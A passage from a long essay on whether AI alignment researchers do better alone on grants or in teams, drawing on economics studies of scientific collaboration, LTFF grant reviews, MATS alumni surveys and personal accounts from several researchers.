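- If the star had provided money or contacts, the loss should have been greater when the star sat on committees that award grants. It wasn't, and the co-authors of especially well-funded stars didn't lose more either.
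- If the star had been a source of ideas, people working on the same topics should have lost most. They did. The quarter of co-authors whose subjects overlapped most with the star's saw their output fall by roughly a further 12%.

Co-authors at the same institution as the star did no worse than those elsewhere, although a university may have given them extra help after the death. The effect was also smaller for older scientists, and disappeared among people about 25 years into their careers. (The study isn't evidence about mentors. It covers people who already had faculty posts, and the star's former students lost no more than anyone else.)

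One co-author of the study later examined, with Azoulay and Christian Fons-Rosen, how a star's death affected the rest of the field. Their abstract, quoted in *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), reports that papers by the star's collaborators fell sharply after the death, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8%. Many of the additional papers came from scientists new to the field, and a disproportionate number became highly cited. The abstract suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star.

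This is probably the best evidence so far for Wentworth's claim that new directions come from people with no commitment to the existing ones. It also complicates the case for working with famous people, because a star can make collaborators more productive while discouraging others from entering the field. A study that follows only the collaborators will miss the second effect. But the newcomers were outsiders only to the topic. They were established scientists from a neighbouring field, and their position was very different from that of someone doing research on a six-month grant.

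### How neighbours become collaborators

Before 1997, laboratories in the same building on the Jussieu campus in Paris were 2.75 times as likely to work together as laboratories in different buildings. Being close may have led them to work together, or people who already wanted to work together may have asked for neighbouring offices. Then the French government banned asbestos, which was all over the campus, and over the next 17 years laboratories had to move, often at short notice and with little say in where they went.

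*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) used 39,527 papers to compare pairs of laboratories before and after the moves, which put 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248. Pairs that became neighbours were about 3.5 times more likely to write a paper together, though this remained rare. In an average year, four in every 1,000 pairs had a joint paper, and becoming neighbours added about 15 per 1,000. The increase didn't appear until at least two years after the move, which suggests that laboratories hadn't arranged to be placed beside partners they already had in mind.

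Most of the increase came from laboratories that had previously shared few topics and cited different papers. Laboratories that read the same literature presumably already knew about each other. Separating two laboratories had no significant effect on whether they worked together, so people who had met as neighbours could apparently keep collaborating at a distance. But their own research became less similar, and they began to cite different work.

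Among pairs that did collaborate, neighbours produced more papers in both the least-cited and the most-cited quarters. Catalini's explanation is that a joint project takes less effort when researchers are close together, so they try ideas that wouldn't have been worth a trip across the campus and also put more work into the good ones. After separation, pairs had fewer papers in the most-cited quarter. This agrees with Lin, Frey and Wu's finding that teams in one place have more breakthroughs, and it comes from a setting where the researchers mostly couldn't choose their location.

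*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Harvard that tested much briefer contact between researchers. Anyone who wanted to enter a competition for $50,000 grants in medical imaging had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, half of each room stood by posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Everybody later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people who shared a room differed from people who didn't only in having had the chance to talk.

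In a trial by Boudreau and colleagues, two people who spent an evening in the same room had a 0.28% chance of applying for a grant together, about 75% higher than the 0.16% chance for two people from different rooms. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, compared with the 11 the researchers would have expected without any effect. Eight extra pairs is a good result for one evening's conversation, but it is a small number to base a theory on, and the main estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The trial also didn't measure the quality of the research.

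Boudreau and colleagues found the strongest effect among people in the same clinical area, whereas in Paris it was strongest among laboratories with little in common. Perhaps researchers can discover a shared problem in 90 minutes but need years as neighbours to see why someone else's problem matters.

### Why mentors, co-authors and neighbours have different effects

An abstract for another version of Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of a department had a large effect on doctoral students and none on professors, but that professors' output depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors. Waldinger attributes this to networks, because doctoral students don't yet know anyone outside their university and can get help only from people inside it.

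Students probably need mentors for training as well as contacts. They have to learn how to pick a problem and how to tell when an argument is wrong, and someone has to teach them this over many months. A professor already has these skills and mostly needs ideas and criticism about one narrow subject, which may come best from someone in another country. The findings on co-authors of star scientists who died fit this explanation, since the effect of the death depended on whether they had worked on the same topics, not on whether they had worked in the same place.

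Working near each other helps people find collaborators. Each pair needs to find each other only once, which is why the Paris laboratories could go on collaborating after the moves separated them. Catalini could find a large effect of proximity when Waldinger found none because Catalini measured who worked with whom, whereas Waldinger measured how much people published. Someone who starts a project with a new neighbour may drop one with an old partner, so proximity can change who works together without increasing how much they publish. Across the Paris campus, the share of work that laboratories did with other laboratories on the campus fell during the moves, because the extra projects with new neighbours didn't make up for those lost with other laboratories there.

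An organisation may provide all of these relationships or only some. A junior employee with an attentive manager has a mentor, while an experienced researcher whose colleagues all study something else has only neighbours. For someone new to alignment, Waldinger's doctoral students are the closest comparison, and the findings on them support Gleave and Ngo. For someone like Wentworth, who already has a research agenda and knows the people in the field, the professors are a closer comparison, and the findings on them suggest that working in a building full of clever people helps less than it seems to. Such a person would do better to look for two or three co-authors who care about the same question.

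The evidence also suggests that independents could find colleagues cheaply by spending some time in a shared office or at workshops, then keeping in touch from wherever they live. The Paris results are a reason to stay longer than a few months if possible, and to keep meeting in person for the most important work.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

Funders also set different terms. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, appoints biomedical scientists for several years at a time and lets them change direction. It is lenient about early failures at the first review, and gives scientists who lose their appointment further support while they look for other funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, mostly pays for projects that scientists have described in detail beforehand, and is less forgiving at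 renewal.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output by 39%, the number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%, and the number of flops by 35%. They counted a paper as a flop if it was cited less, after allowing for age, than the least-cited paper the scientist had written before the appointment. HHMI scientists also moved into new topics more often.

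The share of these scientists' papers that became great successes rose by about 40% (1.96 divided by 1.39). The share that flopped hardly changed, because flops rose by slightly less than total output did. If the estimates are right, patient funding raised the hit rate without the higher failure rate that people usually expect to come with it.

They may well be wrong, because no outside event decided who got the appointments. HHMI chose people it thought exceptional after reading their work and interviewing them, and the study can adjust only for differences that show up in a record of papers, citations and grants. Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists already had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group. Over their whole careers, the ratio was about 2.7. The gap widened by much less than a doubling, so the headline figure depends heavily on how the statistical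 model handles the early lead. The study's method is closer to Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi's matching than to Waldinger's use of expulsions, so its result deserves about as much trust as theirs.

Alignment grants of a few months are nearly the opposite of an HHMI appointment. Someone who wants to spend three years on a hard problem while living on six-month grants needs five renewals. If each has an 80% chance of success, the chance of getting all five is only 33%. With annual grants, which need two renewals, it would be 64%. Researchers also have to apply before their current grant ends, so each six-month renewal application is probably based on about four months of work. A sensible researcher therefore picks a problem that will look good in four months, and loses much of the freedom that Wentworth values.

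Short grants could let a funder who practises hits-based giving start many projects and stop the unpromising ones early, which leaves more money for the rest. This works if the funder can recognise promise after a few months and if people propose the same projects whatever the terms, but neither is safe to assume. Early signs are least informative for the "illegible" problems that tsvibt cares about, and people who know a review is coming will avoid ideas that take two years to show anything.

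HHMI's patient funding also goes to people who have already succeeded. Giving five years of funding to every newcomer with a plausible proposal would cost much more, and it might be unkind if Hobbhahn is right that many of them will have a bad first year alone. The HHMI results better support a short first grant, followed by a long one for those who turn out to be good. By Gleave's account of its renewals, the LTFF gave short first grants far more often than long second ones.

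None of this favours individuals over teams. HHMI scientists ran laboratories, usually at leading universities, where students and junior researchers did much of the work. So when people cite HHMI as a reason to "fund people, not projects", they are describing support for heads of teams. The study supports patient funding for proven researchers, which a funder could offer to a small non-profit as easily as to someone working alone. It also can't show which part of the arrangement helped, because HHMI offers a long horizon, tolerance of failure, freedom to change topic and prestige all at once.

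### From established sciences to alignment

Most of these studies come from the life sciences, where research needs laboratories and expensive equipment. German mathematics in the 1920s and 1930s is a better match for theoretical alignment research, which rarely needs either. Waldinger argues that the results apply to thriving research communities today, because mathematicians then, as now, published in journals, went to conferences and wrote recommendation letters.

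But mathematicians agreed about what counts as a good problem and a correct answer, and Wentworth thinks alignment researchers don't. A professor in Göttingen had decades of technique to pass on, and anyone could check whether a student's proof worked. An alignment mentor may have started only five years before the student, and other researchers may think the mentor's whole approach is mistaken. Such a mentor may teach research skills well and still have poor research taste. So good mentors probably help students less in alignment than they did in German mathematics, and that help is harder to get because students can't easily tell which mentors are good.

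The finding about the deaths of star scientists might apply more strongly to alignment than to medicine, because alignment is a small field in which a few people have a lot of influence on what others read and fund. If outsiders hold back from a large biomedical field because of one eminent scientist, they may well hold back from a small field too. But an alignment researcher can publish on an online forum without anyone's permission, and the field has no established journal whose editors a star could influence.

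The findings about co-authors and neighbours should carry over fairly well to alignment research, since they depend on ordinary facts about how people meet and exchange ideas. The time these effects take to appear is a bigger problem for anyone who expects powerful AI soon. Neighbouring laboratories in Paris took two years or more to start working together, the effect of losing a star scientist took three or four years to show, and Waldinger counted citations over whole careers.

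## What alignment grants and training programmes have produced

Nobody has studied alignment researchers the way Waldinger studied German mathematicians. The field has one outside review of early grants, some surveys of former fellows, and interviews with employers. None of these compares people on grants with similar people in teams, so they can't show which group produces more. They offer better evidence on how people come to work alone and what those people would otherwise have done.

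### Sempere's review of 23 grants

In 2021, Sempere reviewed the LTFF's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. By then, the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. He looked up each remaining recipient on Google and two online forums, deliberately keeping the searches short, and rated each grant against expectations. The averages in the last column are calculated from his totals.

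| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 | $30,000 |
| As successful as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 | $29,000 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 (13%) | $80,000 | $27,000 |
| Not successful | 3 (13%) | $110,000 | $37,000 |
| Very little information | 6 (26%) | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $35,000 |

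Of the 23 grants, 11 went at least as well as expected, six went worse, and six could not be judged because they left too little trace. The success rate was 48% if all six unknown grants failed and 74% if they all succeeded. The range is wider for money (41% to 76%) because the unknown grants were the largest on average. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is lower than his table implies for the number of grants. He found this rate disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that practises hits-based giving.

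A success rate measured against expectations is hard to interpret without knowing what the expectations were. A fund manager may expect very little from a $30,000 grant to a project that is unlikely to succeed, so the grant can meet expectations while producing very little.

Most of these grants weren't for alignment research. Sempere published only two of his ratings, because he thought a bad public rating could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant as more successful than expected. He added that the real test was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which is much harder to measure. The other rating was of the grant to the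 community centre in Moscow, which survived and moved its events online. Because the other ratings are private, outsiders can't see how the alignment researchers were rated. There can't be many of these researchers, since only four of the April 2019 grants paid a single person to do technical alignment research.

The review also included no comparison with research teams. When a reader asked whether organisations or individuals had done better, Sempere said individuals had, but there weren't many organisations. He said most individuals with a research direction had visibly done well, and those who hadn't seemed to have vaguer plans. He acknowledged that a plan may look vague to a reviewer because it failed.

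His most useful finding is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better than the others. A reader of the private version agreed, and distinguished people who had already produced something valuable from people who merely seemed prestigious.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers sometimes chose grantees by their record. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that Wentworth received $35,000 to test his hypothesis about natural abstractions, and that the managers justified the grant by the influence of his earlier work on top safety researchers. But if funders pay only people with a record, newcomers have to do their first research unpaid. That is easier for people with savings, so the rule would also exclude some who would have done well.

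### Why the fund did so little follow-up

Sempere was surprised that neither the LTFF nor one of its large donors had already done such a review. The fund probably had too little staff time to do one. Asya Bergal, who stepped down as chair in 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that managers generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund, and that EA Funds had one full-time employee.

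If six managers each worked seven hours a week for 50 weeks, they would have had 2,100 hours in total. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, so they would have had only about 2.4 hours for each. Following up with earlier grantees would have reduced that further.

The short hours were partly deliberate. When the fund closed, Parikh explained that it had tried to rely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded, because he thought full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of their own. Part-time grantmakers may be better at judging proposals, but they have other jobs and can easily put off checking on old grants.

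The Long-Term Future Fund's public reporting shrank as the fund grew. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) covered only 18 grants and was, by its own description, "substantially delayed". In its next report, the fund said it would probably write just one sentence about most grants in future. Bergal then stopped requiring detailed reports and replaced them with a database, because applications were overwhelming the managers. The fund also began to let grantees opt out of public reporting. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, and 52 grantees in that period had asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. Bergal thought these changes were worthwhile because they let the fund make more good grants, but she accepted that others might disagree.

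Even the Long-Term Future Fund's detailed reports mostly explained why it had made a grant, not what the grant produced. The fund's managers also did not often write down how much value they expected from a grant. One manager guessed that they made explicit estimates of value for between 5% and 20% of grants.

Bergal named seven grants she thought had been great, but didn't claim the list was complete. Five were for a prediction market, a podcast, a forecasting tournament, Miles's videos and MATS, and only two went to individual researchers, David Krueger and Vanessa Kosoy. Her list suggests that some of the fund's best grants to individuals and small projects weren't for research. Research grants may take longer to show results, so the list isn't evidence that they did badly.

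Somebody also asked the fund what share of people on upskilling grants were doing useful work several years later. A manager replied that light internal checks were encouraging and that fuller evaluations would follow, if possible with outside groups. The fund doesn't appear to have published any before it closed. Parikh wrote at the closure that the LTFF's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. Outsiders still have to rely on those people to assess how its alignment researchers did.

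### What MATS alumni did next

MATS has kept better records of its fellows than the LTFF kept of its grantees. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment or control (methods for using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong.

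MATS did not report the survey's publication figures separately for employees and independents. Based on the percentages, about 21 respondents were independent and about 49 had published something. Those 49 could all be among the 51 respondents who weren't independent, or they could include all 21 who were, so the publication rate for independents could be anywhere from zero to 100%. The figures also count work from the fellowship itself, when everyone had a mentor.

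The figures on careers have a similar problem, because only 46% of alumni replied. MATS reported that 78% of those who replied were doing alignment research. The true share for all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were, to about 90%, if all of them were. The 78% is probably too high, because people whose careers have gone well are usually more willing to answer such surveys.

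Respondents valued their peers at least as much as their mentors. Some 82% said that their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The less helpful mentors generally had little time for their fellows or little experience of mentoring. In an earlier retrospective on its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that lack of mentorship and lack of collaborators were among the obstacles that had shrunk the most for fellows. These are all opinions, but they suggest that a newcomer who moves from a grant to a job with a busy manager and no peers may not gain much.

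MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. This time the analysis sorted employers into safety organisations, frontier labs, government and academia, with no category for independent researchers, so it can't be used to compare them with employees either. Some of its figures are also hard to believe, such as those placing 94% of the 18 respondents from one recent cohort at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab.

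The answers about how MATS had helped are more interesting:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |

The written summary of these results puts connections and CVs ahead of skill, though skill tops the table. That ranking makes sense only if the CV, the connections and the reference are counted together, which gives 75 mentions. Respondents could pick several answers, so these may come from far fewer people. Which benefit matters more affects the dispute about independence. If fellowships mainly teach people to do better research, that supports Ngo's advice to find a mentor. If they mainly provide contacts and references, someone without those could be just as good a researcher and still have a much worse career.

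### How people come to be independent

A smaller follow-up describes the independents in more detail. After the main fellowship, fellows could apply for a four-month extension. They needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, which usually came from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. MATS reports on the 36 people who took part between April and July 2024. They mostly lived on personal grants, but they still had a mentor, whom they usually met less often than before, and a staff research manager who helped with planning, feedback and motivation. They could have a desk in London or Berkeley if they wanted one, but nearly half worked remotely.

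About 75% of these fellows published something, whether a paper, a blog post or code. MATS reports in one place that 57% of the whole group had a peer-reviewed paper, and in another that 57% of those who published had one, which would be 43% of the group. Equal numbers of fellows said they had fallen short of, met and exceeded their own goals. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work they could show to others, because ten weeks had been too short.

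This is a good record for people on short grants, and Hobbhahn recommends this arrangement to independents. The record doesn't show how much the mentors and research managers contributed, because no similar group received only the money. Selection may also explain some of the results, since MATS had chosen these people twice by then.

Five months later, 18 of the 36 told MATS what they were doing. Six were independent researchers, four were doing doctorates, three had no work, and one was at a technical safety organisation. In a survey at the end of the extension, almost all respondents had said their first or second choice was to join an existing safety organisation. Many had hoped to work at a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone getting the lab job they had planned on. Several were doing independent research while they looked for a permanent position.

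At least some of these people, then, became independent because their applications failed. If the six independents later published less than colleagues who had been hired, part of the gap would reflect whom employers had chosen. But employers don't select only for research ability. Fellows from outside the United States worried about visas, and many worried about labs that wanted three to five years of engineering experience.

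Things may have improved since. MATS now says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded organisations. It has supported 446 fellows over four years, and they have co-authored more than 150 papers, roughly one for every three fellows. There seems to be no comparable count for people who lived on LTFF grants. MATS's figures also don't show how many alumni have an employer, or what they would have done without the programme. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement for someone to measure these effects, says the organisation's understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be".

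### The applicants nobody followed

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two had published the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months but did not explain which roles it meant.

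Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist then new to AI safety, was struck that some 30% of alumni in the 2024 MATS survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered alignment research without MATS, so the programme could be measuring how well it selects people and presenting that as its effect on them.

She proposes a cheap remedy. Programmes already score their applicants, so they could compare those who only just got in with those who only just missed, and check who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Much of that information is public. The method depends on scores near the cut-off being mostly noise, for which there is some evidence. One senior researcher reviewed early ratings of 60 junior researchers and found that the two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

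The same data could help with the dispute about independence if somebody also recorded how the rejected applicants spent those 18 months. Some of them presumably worked alone on grants, and they would be a much fairer comparison for fellows than independent researchers in general. The results would also help test Linsefors and Bergal's belief that organisations turn away people who would have done well.

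Cohorts are too small for one programme to compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed, so the programmes would have to pool their records. Suppose 60% of the first group were working in the field after 18 months, against 45% of the second. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points either way, so a gap of 15 could easily be chance. With 300 in each group, it would be about eight points, and the gap would be clear.

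Someone who had selected applicants for another programme objected that its three best participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined. No rejected applicant resembles those three, so a comparison at the cut-off would miss most of what the programme is for. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest people are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway. Both points seem right. A typical newcomer could learn from the proposed study how much a fellowship helps, but the study would be much less informative for a funder who practises hits-based giving.

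Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, said in the same discussion that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and that MATS was working on a new analysis of its own. When another participant suggested choosing fellows partly by lottery, Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want the best applicants, and that a weaker cohort would be too great a loss with perhaps a few years left until very powerful AI. These are reasons not to randomise admissions, but a study of old applications would place no burden on mentors.

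Evidence from other programmes has similar limits. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small project teams with a mentor for some weeks, which is nearly the opposite of a solo grant. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the organisers commissioned from Arb Research, estimates that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. From preliminary results, the organisers estimated a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. That is less than the LTFF's average grant, but the camp attracts people who are already interested in the field, and some of those it counts would have become researchers without it.

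Coefficient Giving's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a survey of people who already worked in the field or seemed promising. In 2023, 60% of them said that a programme or organisation the foundation was funding was one of the top four influences on their careers. This shows that such programmes are a common route into the field, but the respondents, like the founders Linsefors mentioned, are mostly people who did well.

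### Too few people to supervise the newcomers

Late in 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations told him they were short of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Money alone doesn't solve this, because each senior researcher can guide only a few people before the quality of that guidance drops. Employers therefore hire very selectively and prefer people who need little supervision. At some larger organisations, the obstacle was bureaucratic limits on headcount, even where there was clearly room to grow.

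This strongly supports the more pessimistic half of Hobbhahn's paradox, that the people who most need a mentor are the ones employers are least able to take on. It also weakens one of Gleave's arguments for grants, that they let people build a record to show employers. The managers Teichman spoke to learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from publications. Someone who works alone for a year may write a good paper and still know nobody who can vouch for them. A weaker paper with a well-known co-author might help them more in getting a job.

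In the interviews, employers mostly wanted researchers who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, but most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the experiments. They also said that three-month projects were often too short to show who could work independently. A longer independent project could show this if someone they trusted had watched it closely. These are impressions from a small number of conversations, and Teichman didn't present them as a quantitative study.

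The number of newcomers has grown very fast. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. Kidd has estimated that the whole field has between 2,000 and 4,000 full-time workers. If both are roughly right, the 2026 graduates will equal at least half of the field's workforce and may outnumber it. Fewer than that will be looking for jobs, because some people attend more than one fellowship and some already have jobs to return to. But the field would still have to grow extremely fast to employ most of the job seekers.

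Fellowships are also hard to get into. Żurek found that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though several take fewer people than they have room for. In an earlier comment, Kidd put MATS's acceptance rate at about 15%. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, or about 5%.

Research managers might relieve some of the pressure. Żurek points out that a good one needn't be a great researcher, and the fellows on the MATS extension found theirs more helpful once their mentors had stepped back. A research manager can tell someone that their plan is too big or that their deadline is six weeks away. Like mentors from outside the field, research managers would probably help experimenters more than people who are still looking for the right question. They are also scarce, according to Żurek.

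### When the alternative is no alignment work

Because mentored places are so scarce, the average difference in output between people on grants and people in teams is a poor guide for a funder. Suppose two newcomers want the same job in a good team, where one would produce 10 points of research a year and the other 9. Either would produce only 4 alone on a grant. The better candidate gets the job. Without a grant, the other leaves the field, and the two produce a total of 10 points a year. With a grant, they produce 14.

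The grant adds 4 points, although research alone is worth less than half as much as research in the team. The usual comparison of 10 with 4 is irrelevant because the second newcomer can't have the job. Thomas-Walters similarly argues that when a fellowship places someone in a job, it adds to the field only if nobody equally good would otherwise have taken it. Here, hiring the better candidate instead of the other adds 1 point to the team's output, but a programme that got the better candidate hired might claim all 10.

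The conclusion changes if the same money could create a second place in the team, since that would add 9 points instead of 4. Gleave had this in mind in 2020 when he said he would rather help organisations grow. The MATS interviews suggest that creating such places is now difficult, at least in the short run, because supervisors' time is scarce. A funder who finds a senior researcher willing to take on one more person should probably pay for that first. For newcomers who still have no place in a team, the choice is between a grant and whatever they would do outside the field.

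The alternatives open to applicants MATS rejects vary a lot. Kidd, who runs the programme, thinks the best option for many of them is a doctorate in computer science or an ordinary technology job where they can build skills, though he recognises that this is deeply unsatisfying for people who expect very powerful AI soon. He also wrote that independent research was a worse option than MATS for many of the proficient researchers and engineers it turned away. His role gives him an interest in believing this, but most fellows who stayed for the extension didn't want to be independent either.

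The invented example counts a doctorate as zero, which understates its value. Somebody who spends four years with a good supervisor in machine learning may come back to alignment as one of the senior people the field lacks. If they take a grant and spend those years working alone instead, the field could end up worse off, even if they publish more about alignment in the meantime. Funding an experienced engineer who would otherwise stay in an unrelated job sacrifices little future research, and Sempere's finding about experience suggests that such a person is a more promising candidate if they have already done some alignment research in their spare time.

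## First-hand accounts of working alone and in teams

Hobbhahn's story of a typical grant, in which the project shrinks until the money runs out, was a guess. Several researchers have published accounts of their own experiences on grants and in teams, including dates, sums of money and many of the mistakes they made. These accounts are too few to settle which arrangement is more productive, but they show how the researchers spent their time. They also help to separate the complaint that independent research is hard to do from the complaint that its results aren't worth much.

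### Wentworth and Byrnes

John Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018. He had already written about alignment in his spare time, but he tried several other things before he settled on it. He received his first grant about a year after he quit. By 2021 he expected to make about $90,000 a year, and each grant application took him about a day.

Few people on personal grants are as secure as he was. When he applied for $35,000 in 2021, four of the six managers at the Long-Term Future Fund gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, liked the project but would have supported it even if he hadn't, because he thought researchers with good past work should have "a sort of tenure".

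By late 2023 Wentworth had a research partner, David Lorell. A year later he estimated that working with Lorell had made him about three times as productive. This is only his impression of his own work, but it is striking because he is the best-known advocate of independence. If he meant that the pair achieves three times what he did alone, their output per person is one and a half times his solo output. The pair would then outperform a nominal group of two Wentworths, whereas most groups in the controlled experiments failed to outperform nominal groups of the same size.

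Having a partner didn't prevent what Wentworth called a pretty major mistake. He and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor that was meant to let users change a picture by adjusting the concepts inside the network that generated it. They took the easiest shortcut at every step and hoped to learn something useful even if the editor failed. It failed, and they learned very little.

They have made more progress on theory. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) describes their main result, the "natural latent". Roughly, this is a summary of a system that someone could work out from several separate parts of it, and that captures everything those parts reveal about each other. In a box of gas, for example, the total energy can be estimated from many different small regions. Wentworth thinks natural latents are a major step towards explaining why different minds would form the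 same concepts, but says the next step is wide open. One reader, who hadn't followed the details since mid-2024, replied that the theory was probably too simple to be useful. So even in Wentworth's case, the results are not clear evidence that independent research works.

Steven Byrnes took fewer risks with his income. He started studying alignment in 2019 as a hobby, while he had a full-time job and children, and hoped at first only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas were bad. He then blogged about different ones for about a year before he applied to the LTFF, which rejected him but told him what was missing. Somebody passed his application on, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later. He kept his job until then, so he had no gap in his income. Joining an organisation would have meant moving to another city, which he didn't want to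 do.

Byrnes studies how to align a future AI that learns in the way the human brain does. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he recalls that his neuroscience research the year before had gone quickly, but that working on the alignment problem itself felt like "laboriously wading through mud, waist deep". Questions in neuroscience have answers, and usually a lot of existing experimental evidence, while the alignment problem he works on may have no solution, and nobody can experiment on an AI that doesn't exist yet. For morale, he kept a list of things he had learned during the year. He published more than a dozen posts, but still sees severe problems with both of his general ideas for a solution.

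Byrnes's coworker Seth Herd found a critical mistake in an early draft of two of the posts, and Byrnes had to rethink and rewrite them completely. Another reader's sceptical questions led directly to two further pieces. Wentworth and Byrnes are good evidence that people can keep going for years without an employer to set their agenda, but they don't show that people can do so without colleagues.

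### Möhn's four years

Richard Möhn had a bachelor's degree in computer science when he began alignment research in April 2016, as a research student at Kagoshima University. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes his next four years. He experimented with interrupting AI systems while they learned, and spent a lot of time applying for jobs and internships. He then supported himself with part-time work. He wrote one program hoping an organisation would hire him for it, and improved the software of another organisation that had turned him down.

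The researcher Paul Christiano paid for nine months of Möhn's work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had decided he needed $5,000 a month. He then applied to the LTFF and one other fund, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp had accepted him for its 2020 programme in Toronto and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't raise the money to take part. He left the field that March.

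Möhn doesn't blame anyone else. He lived far from where alignment researchers meet and didn't want to move, for family reasons. He also knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young researchers in the field. These problems made each other worse, because he needed money to have time to study and travel, but needed results and contacts to get money.

He thought his biggest strategic mistake had been aiming for results and a job from the beginning. He believed he would have produced results much faster once he had funding if he had spent the first two years on the basics of machine learning. Instead, he studied those basics three times and moved between unrelated projects. When Linda Linsefors asked what would have helped, he described a patient mentor with time for a weekly call, who would have noticed the gap in his knowledge and told him to study. He still didn't know how to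 find such a person.

This is close to what Ngo would predict. But there was another remedy besides a mentor in alignment. As one reader pointed out, Möhn could have worked as a machine-learning engineer at almost any company for a year or two and then returned to alignment research. Möhn agreed and couldn't remember why he had dismissed the idea.

He also missed knowing whether his work was any good. He could see whether his software worked, but he always doubted that his research was useful. After he left, he found a software job and later coordinated applications for another AI Safety Camp, a contribution to the field that would not appear in a count of his research.

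### Bailey's grant, fellowship and job

Jay Bailey had about three and a half years' experience as a software engineer and almost none in machine learning when the LTFF gave him an upskilling grant in 2022. According to his *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, he offered the fund a choice of 50%, 75% or 100% of his salary as a contractor. It chose 75% and added money for tutors and computing.

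He had planned about 25 hours of concentrated work a week but managed only about 20 hours a week, counting all work. Most weeks he felt he wasn't getting much done. But by the end he had built a transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models) from scratch, reproduced several learning algorithms and won a place on MATS. People already working in the field saved him a lot of time early on by persuading him that he didn't need a full course in linear algebra before he touched the main programming tools.

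The fellowship went less well. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey says that his goal was to get into MATS, when he should have had a particular kind of research in mind. Two mentors accepted him. One worked on evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, but Bailey doubted that governments or companies would pay attention to the results, so he chose the other. The projects weren't ready when he arrived. While waiting, he and another fellow spent a day or two showing that a model became better at deception when it reasoned step by step. Their mentor asked them not to publish, for fear it would help people build more capable models. Bailey also spent a lot of time studying mathematics, although he doubted he would ever catch up with people who had degrees in it.

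After MATS, Bailey moved into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4, and governments began to take an interest in evaluations after all. Bailey struggled with interpretability. In a two-week trial project he couldn't keep up with his partner, and he gave up when they split the work. By then he had accepted six months of funding for another interpretability project.

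That project stalled too. Bailey found it hard to put in the hours and assumed he was being unproductive. Later he realised he hadn't known how to start. He was also slow to ask his collaborator, Joseph Bloom, for information, because he thought a cleverer person wouldn't have needed it.

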